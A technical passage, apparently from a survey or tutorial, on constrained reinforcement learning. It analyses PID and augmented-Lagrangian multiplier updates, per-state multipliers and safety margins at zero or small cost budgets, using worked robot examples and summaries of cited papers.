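J_prev is the cost of the previous batch, and both J_prev and I start at 0. The designer chooses the nonnegative gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the update is dual ascent with step size K_I.

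The limit on I prevents a long run of low costs from building up a negative total, which would delay the response to a later violation. The limit on ∂ lets the derivative term counter rising costs without slowing their fall. Δ has no such limit, so a cost below the budget lowers λ at once.

The table follows an overshoot with d = 25 and all three gains at 0.1. The cost just before batch 1 was also 20.

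| Batch | Cost | K_P Δ | K_I I | K_D ∂ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Under dual ascent, λ would equal the K_I I column. It would peak in batches 4 and 5, when the cost is already falling, and would still be 3 in batch 6, when the cost is well below the budget. Under PID control, λ peaks in batch 3, when the cost does. The derivative term is largest in batch 2, when the cost has just jumped, and the proportional term brings λ down quickly in batch 6. In a real run, the stronger early response would also change the later costs and reduce the overshoot.

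### Why the proportional term damps oscillations

A problem with one variable shows the effect. Suppose the agent earns a reward of x and must keep x = 0. If x and λ change continuously along their gradients, then

dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = αx,

where α is the learning rate of λ. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = −αx. This is the equation of a spring without friction, so x oscillates forever. A proportional term with strength β changes the second equation to dλ/dt = αx + β dx/dt, and the result becomes

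d²x/dt² = −αx − β dx/dt.

The new term acts as friction, so the oscillation dies out. Stooke and colleagues derive the general version for a constraint g(x) = 0 with many variables. The added friction is β∇g∇gᵀ, where ∇g is the gradient of g. It acts along that gradient and grows with the square of the gradient's length.

### Stooke and colleagues' experiments

The experiments used four Safety Gym environments. The cost limit was 25 in PointGoal1 and 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, while DoggoButton1 was tested with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Doggo is a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The learning algorithm was PPO with a network with memory. The main baseline was the same algorithm with K_P = K_D = 0, and both versions divided the combined signal by 1 + λ. Unconstrained PPO exceeded every limit, so none was trivial to meet.

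To measure violations during training, Stooke and colleagues add up the excess cost over all updates:

C_FOM = Σ_k max( 0, D_k − d ),

where D_k is the average undiscounted cost per episode at update k. If d = 25 and three successive costs are 35, 15 and 30, the sum is 10 + 0 + 5 = 15. A low cost in one batch therefore does not make up for a high cost in another.

In DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. In DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1 and four runs per setting. Without the proportional term, raising K_I eventually removed the oscillations but lowered the return. In DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.1, λ swung between extremes from batch to batch and disrupted reward learning, which may explain the lower return. With the proportional term, the cost was steady for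 K_I above 0.0001 and the return stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1, so both held over about three orders of magnitude. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced C_FOM whenever K_I was below 0.1.

One experiment tested the derivative term by raising the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. The derivative term slowed the rise in cost and reduced the overshoot. PointGoal1's initial limit of 10 is the lowest in the paper.

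They also addressed the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, λ and all the gains must be ten times larger too. They therefore multiply the cost gradient by β_k, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. In PointGoal1, the learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

PID control removes the oscillations that the learning loop creates, but λ still responds to outside changes in the cost. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies costs that slowly rise and fall. At some frequencies, λ can lock into a persistent oscillation slower than the change in cost. At one setting where the theory predicted locking, the PID agent locked in only 2 of 50 runs. But λ followed the rise and fall of the cost, and PID control recovered only a fifth to a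 quarter of the return that the plain Lagrangian agent lost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes estimating such disturbances during training and compensating for them directly.

### The update at a budget of zero

At d = 0, Δ equals the measured cost, so I is the sum of all measured costs so far and, like λ under dual ascent, can only grow. In a batch without a violation, J_C = 0, so Δ = 0 and ∂ = 0, and

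λ = K_I × (total measured cost so far).

This is exactly the value that dual ascent would give for the same costs, starting from λ = 0 with step size K_I.

Suppose each batch has 100 episodes, K_I = 10 and K_P = K_D = 100. One violation gives a measured cost of 0.01 and adds 0.1 to the integral term. After 500 violations, the integral term is 50. The next ten batches contain one violation, in batch 4.

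| Batch | Measured cost | K_P Δ | K_I I | K_D ∂ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 50.1 | 1 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |

With a budget of 0.001, the integral term would instead end the ten batches at 50, where it began.

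In their experiments, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms over many batches, so they would fade gradually. With their settings, the proportional term would be 0.05 in batch 4 and still about 0.04 in batch 10. The derivative term would be 0.1 in batch 4 and reach zero in batch 19, because the program compares the smoothed cost with its value 15 batches earlier. The violation would have a lasting effect only on the integral term.

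The temporary rise in λ helps somewhat because the algorithm computes λ before using the same batch to update the policy, so the higher penalty applies to the batch that contains the violation. However, a proportional term alone cannot enforce a zero budget. For the warehouse robot with two routes, λ must be at least 100 to deter the shortcut. If λ = K_P J_C, the cost J_C must stay at 100/K_P to keep λ at 100. Even with K_P = 100,000, the robot would still break the rule once in 1,000 episodes. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep the integral term, which they say is necessary to eliminate persistent violations.

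The friction from the proportional term also weakens near compliance. A compliant policy already has the lowest possible cost, so if the cost is smooth and the policy's parameters can move freely, the cost gradient is zero there. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, show that PI control has the same convergence guarantees as a method with an added quadratic penalty. But the guarantees cover only regular solutions, where the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, and they can't be if one of them is zero. The equivalence between the two methods also requires a single gradient step on the policy per change of λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues' PPO takes eight.

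The reward scaling has a similar weakness. In a batch without violations, the cost gradient comes only from errors in the network's cost predictions. As these errors shrink, β_k can become very large because the length of that gradient is in its denominator.

PID control damps oscillations caused by lag, but it does not create the strictly feasible policy that Slater's condition requires. If such a policy exists, the agent can make Δ, the cost minus the budget, negative and so lower the integral. With a zero budget, no policy can do this, whatever the gains, because cost cannot be negative. The integral term also still needs as many violations as dual ascent to reach a given value, unless temporary increases in the multiplier from the proportional and derivative terms change the policy sooner.

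### Leaky and capped integrals

One way to let λ fall at a zero budget is to make the integral leak. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, were concerned that the integral grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. They replace the sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w (Δ − I), with 0 < w ≤ 1.

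At d = 0 and w = 0.1, each clean batch removes 10% of I, so I halves in about seven batches. The agent is no longer stuck with a high λ from early training, but the deterrent fades as well. Once λ falls below 100, the robot with two routes goes back to the shortcut. If the cost stays at c, I settles at c and λ at (K_P + K_I)c, so the leak has turned the integral into a second proportional term. The robot's long-run violation rate is about 100/(K_P + K_I), which is above zero for any finite gains. (The paper's pseudocode does not match its formula. It adds w max(0, Δ − I), so I never falls, but it also never exceeds the largest value of Δ so far.)

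A quadratic penalty on λ has a similar drawback. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, λ then stays at zero unless the average cost exceeds the budget. With a zero budget, λ is therefore zero for a compliant agent, so no cost penalty keeps it compliant.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) instead caps the multiplier, keeping λ between 0 and 50, and stops adding to the integral while λ is at the cap and the cost is still above the limit. A cap keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward too heavily, but it fails if the smallest exact multiplier is higher than the cap. With a cap of 50, the robot with two routes would always take the shortcut. Without a Slater margin, the designer has to guess how large a cap is sufficient. Hou and colleagues state that their theoretical results do not establish convergence or safety.

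Their version of the update would also behave oddly at d = 0, because it adds the integral term to the previous λ instead of computing λ afresh. After a single violation with a measured cost of 0.01 and K_I = 10, λ would rise by 0.1 in every later batch, even if those batches had no violations. It would reach the cap of 50 within about 500 batches and then act as a fixed penalty.

Other safeguards have no effect at a zero budget because they act only when the cost falls below the limit. *SPPID* (2026) uses a controller whose integral decays towards zero, but only while the multiplier is at its lower limit of zero. With non-negative costs, the controller's output never falls below zero, so the decay never starts. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) discuss a method that resets λ to zero as soon as the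 cost is below its limit, and warn that noisy estimates can trigger a reset by mistake. At a zero budget the cost is never below its limit, so the reset never happens. If a designer instead reset λ after every batch without violations, a robot that rarely breaks the rule would lose its whole penalty after most batches.

### Gradient and PID updates on eight tasks

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025, revised March 2026) compares the two update rules at different cost limits on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. In four of them a Point robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot must respect a speed limit.

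Spoor and colleagues first trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run, and plotted the final return against the final cost. Each curve is an estimate of the budget-value function v(d). In the Circle task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and flatter above it, so lowering the limit by one unit loses much more return when the limit is already tight. Hopper's curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The true v(d) is concave, so it cannot become steeper again as d increases. Imperfect training could explain the shape. The reward scaling used in every run could also explain it, because it makes the effective penalty per unit of cost λβ_k, which can change during training even when λ is fixed.

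They then compared gradient ascent, PID control and a fixed λ chosen from the curves. The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. The table gives the average return, then the average cost, for the two adaptive rules on the speed tasks.

| Task | Gradient, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 | Gradient, limit 400 | PID, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
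| Walker2d | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Spoor and colleagues count a method as successful only if its average cost meets the limit. On Hopper, gradient ascent was the better adaptive rule at a cost limit of 25 and PID control was better at 400, while on Ant the order was reversed. Results often varied more between seeds than between the two rules. For example, PID control's return on Ant at 400 had a standard deviation of 4,392. The fixed multipliers were also unreliable. Those chosen for a cost of 25 gave average costs between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four speed tasks, and the average return on Ant was negative.

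The study is weak evidence about damping because its gains were K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. With these gains, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to λ when the cost is 25 above the limit, whereas the fixed multipliers chosen for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 to 4.33. The PID rule was therefore close to slow integral control. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

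The lowest limit in the comparison is 10, though the paper recommends limits as low as 5 for the speed tasks in future benchmarks. A limit of 5 still leaves a Slater margin on Walker2d, because the fixed multiplier produced an average cost of 2.96 there. On the navigation tasks, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 increased the chosen fixed multiplier by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.1. Two limits are too few to show whether the multiplier would level off as the limit approaches zero, as it does for the two routes, or grow without bound, as in the speed problem.

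## Augmented Lagrangians and a multiplier for every state

PID control changes the update rule for λ, but the penalty is still λ times the cost. An augmented Lagrangian adds a second penalty, proportional to the square of the cost, which discourages frequent violations even while λ is too low. With this penalty, the robot with two routes can comply after a single update of λ. In the speed problem, where no exact multiplier exists, λ keeps growing as before. Several algorithms adapt the augmented Lagrangian to problems with a separate constraint at every time step or in every state. Others replace the 0-or-1 cost with a signed safety margin, which makes strictly feasible policies possible again.

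### The quadratic penalty at a budget of zero

The method first turns the inequality J_c(π) ≤ d into an equation. A slack variable s ≥ 0 stands for the unused budget, so that J_c(π) − d + s = 0. With a penalty weight ρ > 0, the agent maximises

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d + s) − (ρ/2) (J_c(π) − d + s)²

over both π and s. For a given policy, the best slack is max(0, d − J_c(π) − λ/ρ). Substituting it gives the augmented Lagrangian

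L_ρ(π, λ) = J_r(π) − [ max( 0, λ + ρ(J_c(π) − d) )² − λ² ] / (2ρ).

Once the agent has found a policy that maximises L_ρ, the multiplier changes to

λ ← max( 0, λ + ρ (J_c(π) − d) ).

This is the dual ascent step with step size ρ, but the policy in it now maximises L_ρ instead of the ordinary Lagrangian.

At a positive budget, as *CSPO* points out, the quadratic penalty begins before any violation of the constraint, once the cost rises above d − λ/ρ. At d = 0 there is no room for this early warning, because the cost cannot be below the budget. The best slack is always 0, and the formulas become

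L_ρ(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) − (ρ/2) J_c(π)² and λ ← λ + ρJ_c(π).

So λ still cannot fall. The new term raises the marginal penalty on cost from λ to λ + ρJ_c(π), so the penalty is higher for policies that break the rule more often. This makes each round of training harder. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the agent is in effect maximising a reward that changes with its policy, whereas the usual equations of reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward.

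### Two routes: compliance after one update

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, for a reward of 9 + p and a cost of 0.01p. With ρ = 10,000 and λ = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is

9 + p − 5,000 (0.01p)² = 9 + p − 0.5p².

This is largest at p = 1, so the robot takes the shortcut every time, at a cost of 0.01. The update then raises λ by 10,000 × 0.01, to 100. The linear penalty now cancels the shortcut's extra reward and leaves 9 − 0.5p², so the best choice is p = 0. With an ordinary Lagrangian, the routes would tie at λ = 100. The quadratic term breaks the tie in favour of the safe route. It does so whenever λ is exact, because no policy's ordinary Lagrangian then exceeds v(0), and the quadratic term lowers the total for any policy with positive cost.

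A smaller ρ takes more updates. At ρ = 1,000, each update adds 10 to λ, so the robot needs ten. A quadratic penalty alone, with λ fixed at 0, never makes the robot comply. For any ρ above 10,000, the robot would take the shortcut with probability 10,000/ρ and break the rule with probability 100/ρ, which is still 0.0001 at ρ = 1,000,000.

In any finite problem with a compliant policy, λ reaches an exact value after finitely many updates if the agent maximises L_ρ perfectly each time. Real agents maximise it only approximately, and Lu and colleagues analyse that case. When the policy is a table of action probabilities, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to find a policy within ε of both the best reward and the budget. Their proof uses the linear program and does not assume a strictly feasible policy. But the guarantee allows a cost of up to ε, and for ε = 0.001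 the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹⁸. They also assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A zero budget is then infeasible if even one state makes a violation unavoidable, such as a position too close to the edge of the loading dock at high speed.

In a small grid world with a cliff, Lu and colleagues found that the method converged smoothly while a primal-dual method kept oscillating. On Safety-Gymnasium, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

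### The speed problem: a quadratic is flat at zero

In the speed problem, the robot earns a reward equal to its speed a and breaks the rule with probability a². With ρ = 100, the augmented Lagrangian is a − λa² − 50a⁴, and the first four updates are as follows.

| Update | λ before | Best speed | Violation probability | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 4.3 |
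| 3 | 4.3 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 5.9 |

λ never settles. After 1,000 updates it is about 42 and the speed about 0.012. By then the quadratic term has almost no effect, and λ grows as the cube root of the number of updates, as it does under dual ascent.

For the augmented Lagrangian to enforce the rule, no policy with a small cost d may gain more reward than it loses to the penalty:

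v(d) − v(0) ≤ λd + (ρ/2)d², or (v(d) − v(0))/d ≤ λ + ρd/2.

As d approaches 0, the term ρd/2 vanishes for every finite ρ, so λ alone must be at least the slope of v at 0. When v is concave, this slope is also the smallest exact multiplier, so the quadratic term helps the agent reach the λ it needs but does not reduce that λ.

A linear exact penalty subtracts κ max(0, J_c − d) from the reward for some fixed κ, so its slope jumps from zero to κ where the cost reaches the budget. With a zero budget and a non-negative cost, the maximum has no effect, and the penalty gives the ordinary Lagrangian with λ fixed at κ. Any κ above 100 makes the robot take the long route without any multiplier updates, but no finite κ works in the speed problem. Subtracting κ√J_c, which is steeper near zero, would work there. Since √J_c equals a, this penalty cancels the gain from speed whenever κ is at least 1.

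### Squaring an estimate of a rare event

These calculations assume that the agent knows J_c, but it has to estimate J_c from a batch of episodes. Suppose the robot breaks the rule with probability 0.001 in each episode and each batch has 100 episodes. The variance of the estimate is about 0.001/100 = 0.00001, which is ten times the true J_c². On average, the squared estimate equals the true J_c² plus this variance, so it is about 11 times the true value. In a single batch, the squared estimate is 0 about nine times out of ten, and otherwise at least 0.0001, which is 100 times the true value.

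The noise also changes how the penalty works. If the agent uses the same batch to estimate the cost and its gradient, the quadratic term penalises each violating episode by ρ times the measured cost. Each such episode adds 0.01 to the measured cost, so its penalty is at least 0.01ρ, however rare violations are. At ρ = 10,000, the average penalty is about 110, although the correct value, ρJ_c, is 10. The term therefore acts mainly as a linear penalty of ρ divided by the batch size. This may help at a zero budget, but a designer who doubles the batch size would accidentally halve the penalty. Estimating the cost from a separate batch removes the bias, but the quadratic term then ignores about nine in ten violations and penalises the rest by at least 100 each.

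The square-root penalty has the opposite bias. With the same batches, the average estimate of √J_c is about 0.01, less than a third of the true value of 0.032.

The update to λ is just as sensitive. At ρ = 10,000, a batch with one violation adds 100 to λ and a batch with two adds 200. With a zero budget, these increases are permanent. According to *CSPO*, using the same ρ for both the penalty and the update can make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate in deep reinforcement learning.

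### A constraint at every time step

Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, square the cost of each step rather than an estimated total. They require E[g] ≤ 0 at every time step, where g is positive when the state or action is unsafe. In principle, each time step needs its own multiplier, but they show that one is enough if every policy that meets the constraint on the discounted sum also meets it at each step. A signed g can break this condition because a safe step can offset an unsafe one, so they replace g with g₊ = max(0, g), which, like an automaton cost, is never negative.

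The replacement creates a gap in their proof of strong duality. The proof relies on the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which requires a strictly feasible policy, and no policy is strictly feasible with g₊. Li and colleagues assume only that the set of feasible policies has a non-empty relative interior, a weaker condition that even a set with a single policy meets. For finite problems, strong duality follows from linear programming without Slater's condition.

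The agent then maximises the ordinary expected sum of the modified reward

r − λg₊ − (ρ/2)g₊².

This reward does not depend on the policy, so any standard algorithm can optimize it. After each round of training, λ rises in proportion to the measured total of g₊, and the designer can increase ρ by a fixed factor. For an automaton cost, g₊ is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. The reward becomes r − (λ + ρ/2)g₊, and the quadratic term reduces to a fixed linear penalty of ρ/2. With any ρ above 200, the robot would take the long route from the start.

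Li and colleagues prove that the reward approaches the best feasible reward as ρ grows, provided that an optimal policy never makes g positive. Their proof shows that each violating policy does worse than a compliant one at some finite ρ, but that ρ can differ from policy to policy. In the speed problem, a large enough ρ rules out any given positive speed, but at every finite ρ the best choice is still some slower positive speed.

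They tested the method on three problems. In a 10-by-3 grid with unsafe cells, the policy converged faster and broke the constraint less with ρ = 1 or 2 than with ρ = 0. The cost was 0 or 1 and ρ was fixed, so ρ = 2 had the same effect as starting λ at 1. The second problem, a pendulum that had to avoid a range of angles, also had a 0-or-1 cost. A larger initial ρ reduced violations and made them much more consistent between runs. Only the third problem, a Half Cheetah with a speed limit of 1, had a graded cost, for which squaring makes a real difference. Larger penalties again led to faster convergence and fewer violations, but an initial ρ of 2 inhibited exploration and made the policy overcautious.

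### Feasible Actor-Critic: one multiplier per state

A constraint on average cost lets safe starting states compensate for dangerous ones. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the expected cost v_c(s) to stay within the budget d from each starting state s where some policy can achieve this. A neural network outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state and is trained by dual ascent on v_c(s) − d.

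At a zero budget, if every starting state is feasible, constraining the average cost over starting states is equivalent to constraining the cost from each one, because non-negative costs average zero only if they are all zero. Separate multipliers can still help. If a multiplier of 100 is enough for one starting state but another needs a million, a single λ would have to reach a million for both. Separate multipliers also limit the effect of infeasible starting states. If the robot sometimes starts on a conveyor belt that may carry it into the corridor, a single λ rises forever, whereas with separate multipliers only the one for that starting state does.

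Ma and colleagues use the size of λ(s) to classify states:

| λ(s) | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| zero | well inside the feasible region |
| finite | on its boundary |
| infinite | infeasible under every policy |

The first two rows follow from complementary slackness, the condition that λ(s) must be zero wherever the cost is strictly below the budget. The third follows from dual ascent, which raises λ(s) at every update if every policy exceeds the budget from s. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose from the scale of their rewards and costs.

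This classification becomes unreliable at d = 0. A feasible state has a cost of exactly 0, so it is never strictly below the budget, and complementary slackness allows any λ(s). A diverging multiplier does not prove infeasibility, since λ also diverges in the speed problem, where the robot could comply by standing still. The violation rate is a better guide to feasibility, as it is with a single multiplier.

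The Safety Gym experiments had a positive budget, which allowed unsafe actions on up to 10% of steps. The table gives how many of the 100 test episodes exceeded this rate, then the average return at the end of training.

| Task | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | 3 / 17.1 | 73 / 25.7 | 52 / 18.8 | 66 / 20.5 |
| Car-Goal | 8 / 7.5 | 77 / 18.6 | 69 / 12.5 | 47 / 11.0 |

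The large difference in safety does not isolate the effect of separate multipliers. Feasible Actor-Critic was off-policy, while the other three methods were not. Its average rate of unsafe actions was also only about 6%, well under the limit, which by itself makes bad episodes rarer. To keep training stable, Ma and colleagues started the multiplier network only once the predicted cost was close to the budget, and they acknowledge that oscillation remains a problem.

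### Training the multiplier network by regression

A multiplier network also oscillates because one set of weights determines λ(s) for all states, so a correction in one state changes λ in the others. Suppose the network is λ(s) = wφ(s), with φ = 1 at the doorway and φ = 3 at the charging station. If the doorway has a cost of 0.1 and the station has none, a gradient step with step size α raises λ by 0.1α at the doorway and by 0.3α at the station, even though the station is safe.

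Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two forms of this problem. The network can penalise safe regions near a hazard, and it can forget the penalty for a hazard that the policy has stopped visiting. Their algorithm, ALaM, works as follows:

1. Train the policy on the augmented Lagrangian, with a linear and a quadratic penalty for the predicted cost F(s) in each state.
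2. For each state, compute the target max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).
3. Fit the multiplier network to these targets by least squares.
4. If the root mean square violation exceeds 1/ρ, raise ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

Ideally, the regression in step 3 leaves λ unchanged at the charging station, because the target there equals the current value. But its first gradient step moves the weights in the same direction as dual ascent, since the target differs from λ(s) by ρF(s) unless it is cut off at zero. Any benefit over dual ascent must come from later steps towards the same target. ALaM takes five small steps every 200 policy updates.

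Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem. They assume that the agent maximises the augmented Lagrangian exactly, that the network fits its targets exactly, and that reward and cost are bounded and continuous in the policy, with reward concave and cost convex. The speed problem satisfies the conditions on reward and cost, because a is concave and a² is convex, but it has no optimal multiplier and λ diverges. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes without proof that an optimal multiplier exists. The continuity assumption is also doubtful for the 0-or-1 cost in their experiments. In a deterministic environment, a car that stops just short of a boundary has a cost of 0, and braking slightly less can make the cost jump.

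The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. Zhang and colleagues report learning curves and normalised averages that show ALaM with the best overall combination of return and cost. Feasible Actor-Critic oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method with a single multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. When the team replaced the regression with ordinary gradient ascent, ALaM oscillated more.

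None of these runs had a zero budget. To avoid overcautious policies, Zhang and colleagues allowed a predicted discounted cost of up to 0.1 in each state. The shortcut, with a violation probability of 0.01, would easily meet that limit.

In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) use the same tolerance for a related measure of danger, E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. They explain that this quantity is never negative, so approximation error makes a network's estimate positive almost everywhere. With a tolerance of zero, nearly every state would appear infeasible, and multipliers trained on such estimates would rise in nearly every state.

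They also describe a "safety paradox" in which a safer policy generates fewer violations from which to learn what is dangerous. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the upper bound on the estimate's relative error grows as violations become rarer. The sampling calculation above also suggests that the error itself grows, although a growing bound does not prove this. To counter the problem, Yang and colleagues train a second policy to seek out violations, which collects half of the data when more than 95% of states appear feasible. Deliberately seeking violations is reasonable in a simulator but hardly in a real warehouse.

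### Signed safety margins

A signed margin h(s) is like the safety value of Manganaris and colleagues with the sign reversed, so it is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use one for a quadrotor that must keep its altitude z between 0.5 and 1.5:

h = max(0.5 − z, z − 1.5).

At an altitude of 1.0 the margin is −0.5, and at 1.49 it is −0.01. A quadrotor that stays near the middle has slack, so a strictly feasible policy can exist.

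Adding up the margins would destroy the safety rule. Suppose each compliant step contributes −0.01 and each violation +1. A hundred compliant steps then pay for one violation, and an episode of 1,000 steps can contain nine violations and still have a negative total. Yu and colleagues therefore take the largest margin on the trajectory,

V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t),

and require V_h(s) ≤ 0. A single violation makes the maximum positive, however many safe steps come before or after it. An agent can learn this value from one step to the next, because

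V_h(s) = max( h(s), V_h(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state.

Both the sign and the maximum are necessary. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar recursion with a 0-or-1 indicator of violation. The result is never negative, so a budget of zero again leaves no slack.

In a random environment, averaging the maximum over episodes brings the trade-off back, as does the expected minimum that Manganaris and colleagues use. If the maximum is −m in a compliant episode and +M in a violating one, an average of at most zero permits a violation probability of up to m/(m + M). Relabelling compliance as −1 and violation as +1 would provide plenty of slack but permit violations in up to half of all episodes. Yu and colleagues avoid this by assuming deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, so that each starting state has only one trajectory.

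Even then, a strictly feasible policy is not enough for the usual proofs of strong duality to apply, because a maximum over time is not a sum over steps and so is not linear in the occupancy measure. If an exact multiplier exists, though, the slack limits its size. Suppose that, from a given starting state, a policy with a maximum margin of −0.5 earns 1 less than the best safe policy. By the same argument as for ordinary costs, no exact multiplier can then exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

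Yu and colleagues also learn one multiplier per state, and cap it so that it doesn't diverge in infeasible states. The multiplier network learns more slowly than the policy, which learns more slowly than the value estimates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this lets the multipliers reflect long-run trends in the feasibility of states. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy. Their "strict feasibility" assumption requires only V_h ≤ 0, which is ordinary feasibility.

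For a simple system with a known answer, the method learned almost exactly the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe. The quadrotor had to follow a circle that partly left the permitted band. It learned to track the circle inside the band with no violations. A Lagrangian method with a cumulative cost earned more reward but broke the limits. These results describe the trained policies. Early in training, the method caused more violations because it explored the boundary of the safe region instead of staying well inside it.

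## Replacing zero with a small positive budget

A designer can keep the automaton cost, rather than switch to signed margins, and create slack by raising the budget from zero to a small positive number d. If some policy always obeys the rule, its cost is zero, so Slater's condition holds with a margin of d. No policy can have a larger margin because costs are never negative. The standard theorems then apply, but the budget allows the agent to break the rule with a small probability, and the amount of data the agent needs can grow quickly as d shrinks.

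A small positive budget does not help if unavoidable violations exceed it. The conveyor belt carries the robot into the corridor in 2% of episodes under any policy, so a budget of 0.001 is as infeasible as a budget of zero, and a budget of 0.03 leaves a margin of only 0.01.

### The multiplier at a small budget

If π̄ is the best compliant policy, the usual bound on the optimal multiplier becomes

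λ* ≤ (v(d) − v(0)) / d.

The right-hand side is the average slope of v between 0 and d, and λ* is the slope at d. Since v is concave, the slope at d cannot exceed the average. The three problems solved by hand give the following values.

| Problem | d | Best reward v(d) | λ* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 0.001 | 9.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous speed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Continuous speed | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
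| Free waiting | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the two-route problem, the robot takes the shortcut 10% of the time and earns 9.1. The multiplier is the same as at a zero budget, but it is now the only optimal one. The speed problem had no exact multiplier at d = 0, but it has one for every positive d. That multiplier grows tenfold each time the budget is cut by a factor of 100.

In the free-waiting problem, a small positive budget removes the duality gap, but it also changes the original solution, which was never to cross. At d = 0.001 the robot can wait ten rounds, cross with a risk of 0.00098 and earn the full reward of 1. A small positive budget therefore approximates a zero budget well only if v does not jump at zero.

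A positive budget also removes the difficulty with softmax policies, which can never rule out an action completely. To keep the shortcut's probability at or below 10%, the long route's score only has to be about 2.2 higher than the shortcut's.

### What the budget permits

A violation probability of 0.001 per episode means 1,000 expected violations in a million episodes. If the robots in a warehouse make 10,000 trips a day and each trip is an episode, there will be ten violations a day on average.

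The violations need not be spread evenly. Suppose one trip in 1,000 starts from a charging station beside the corridor, and the robot breaks the rule on all of those trips and no others. Its average cost is 0.001, so it meets the budget.

With discounting, the budget allows a much higher probability of violation late in an episode than early on. The table shows the largest violation probability that a discounted budget of 0.01 allows at a given step when γ = 0.99 and violations can occur only at that step.

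| Step of the violation | Weight γᵗ | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 100% |

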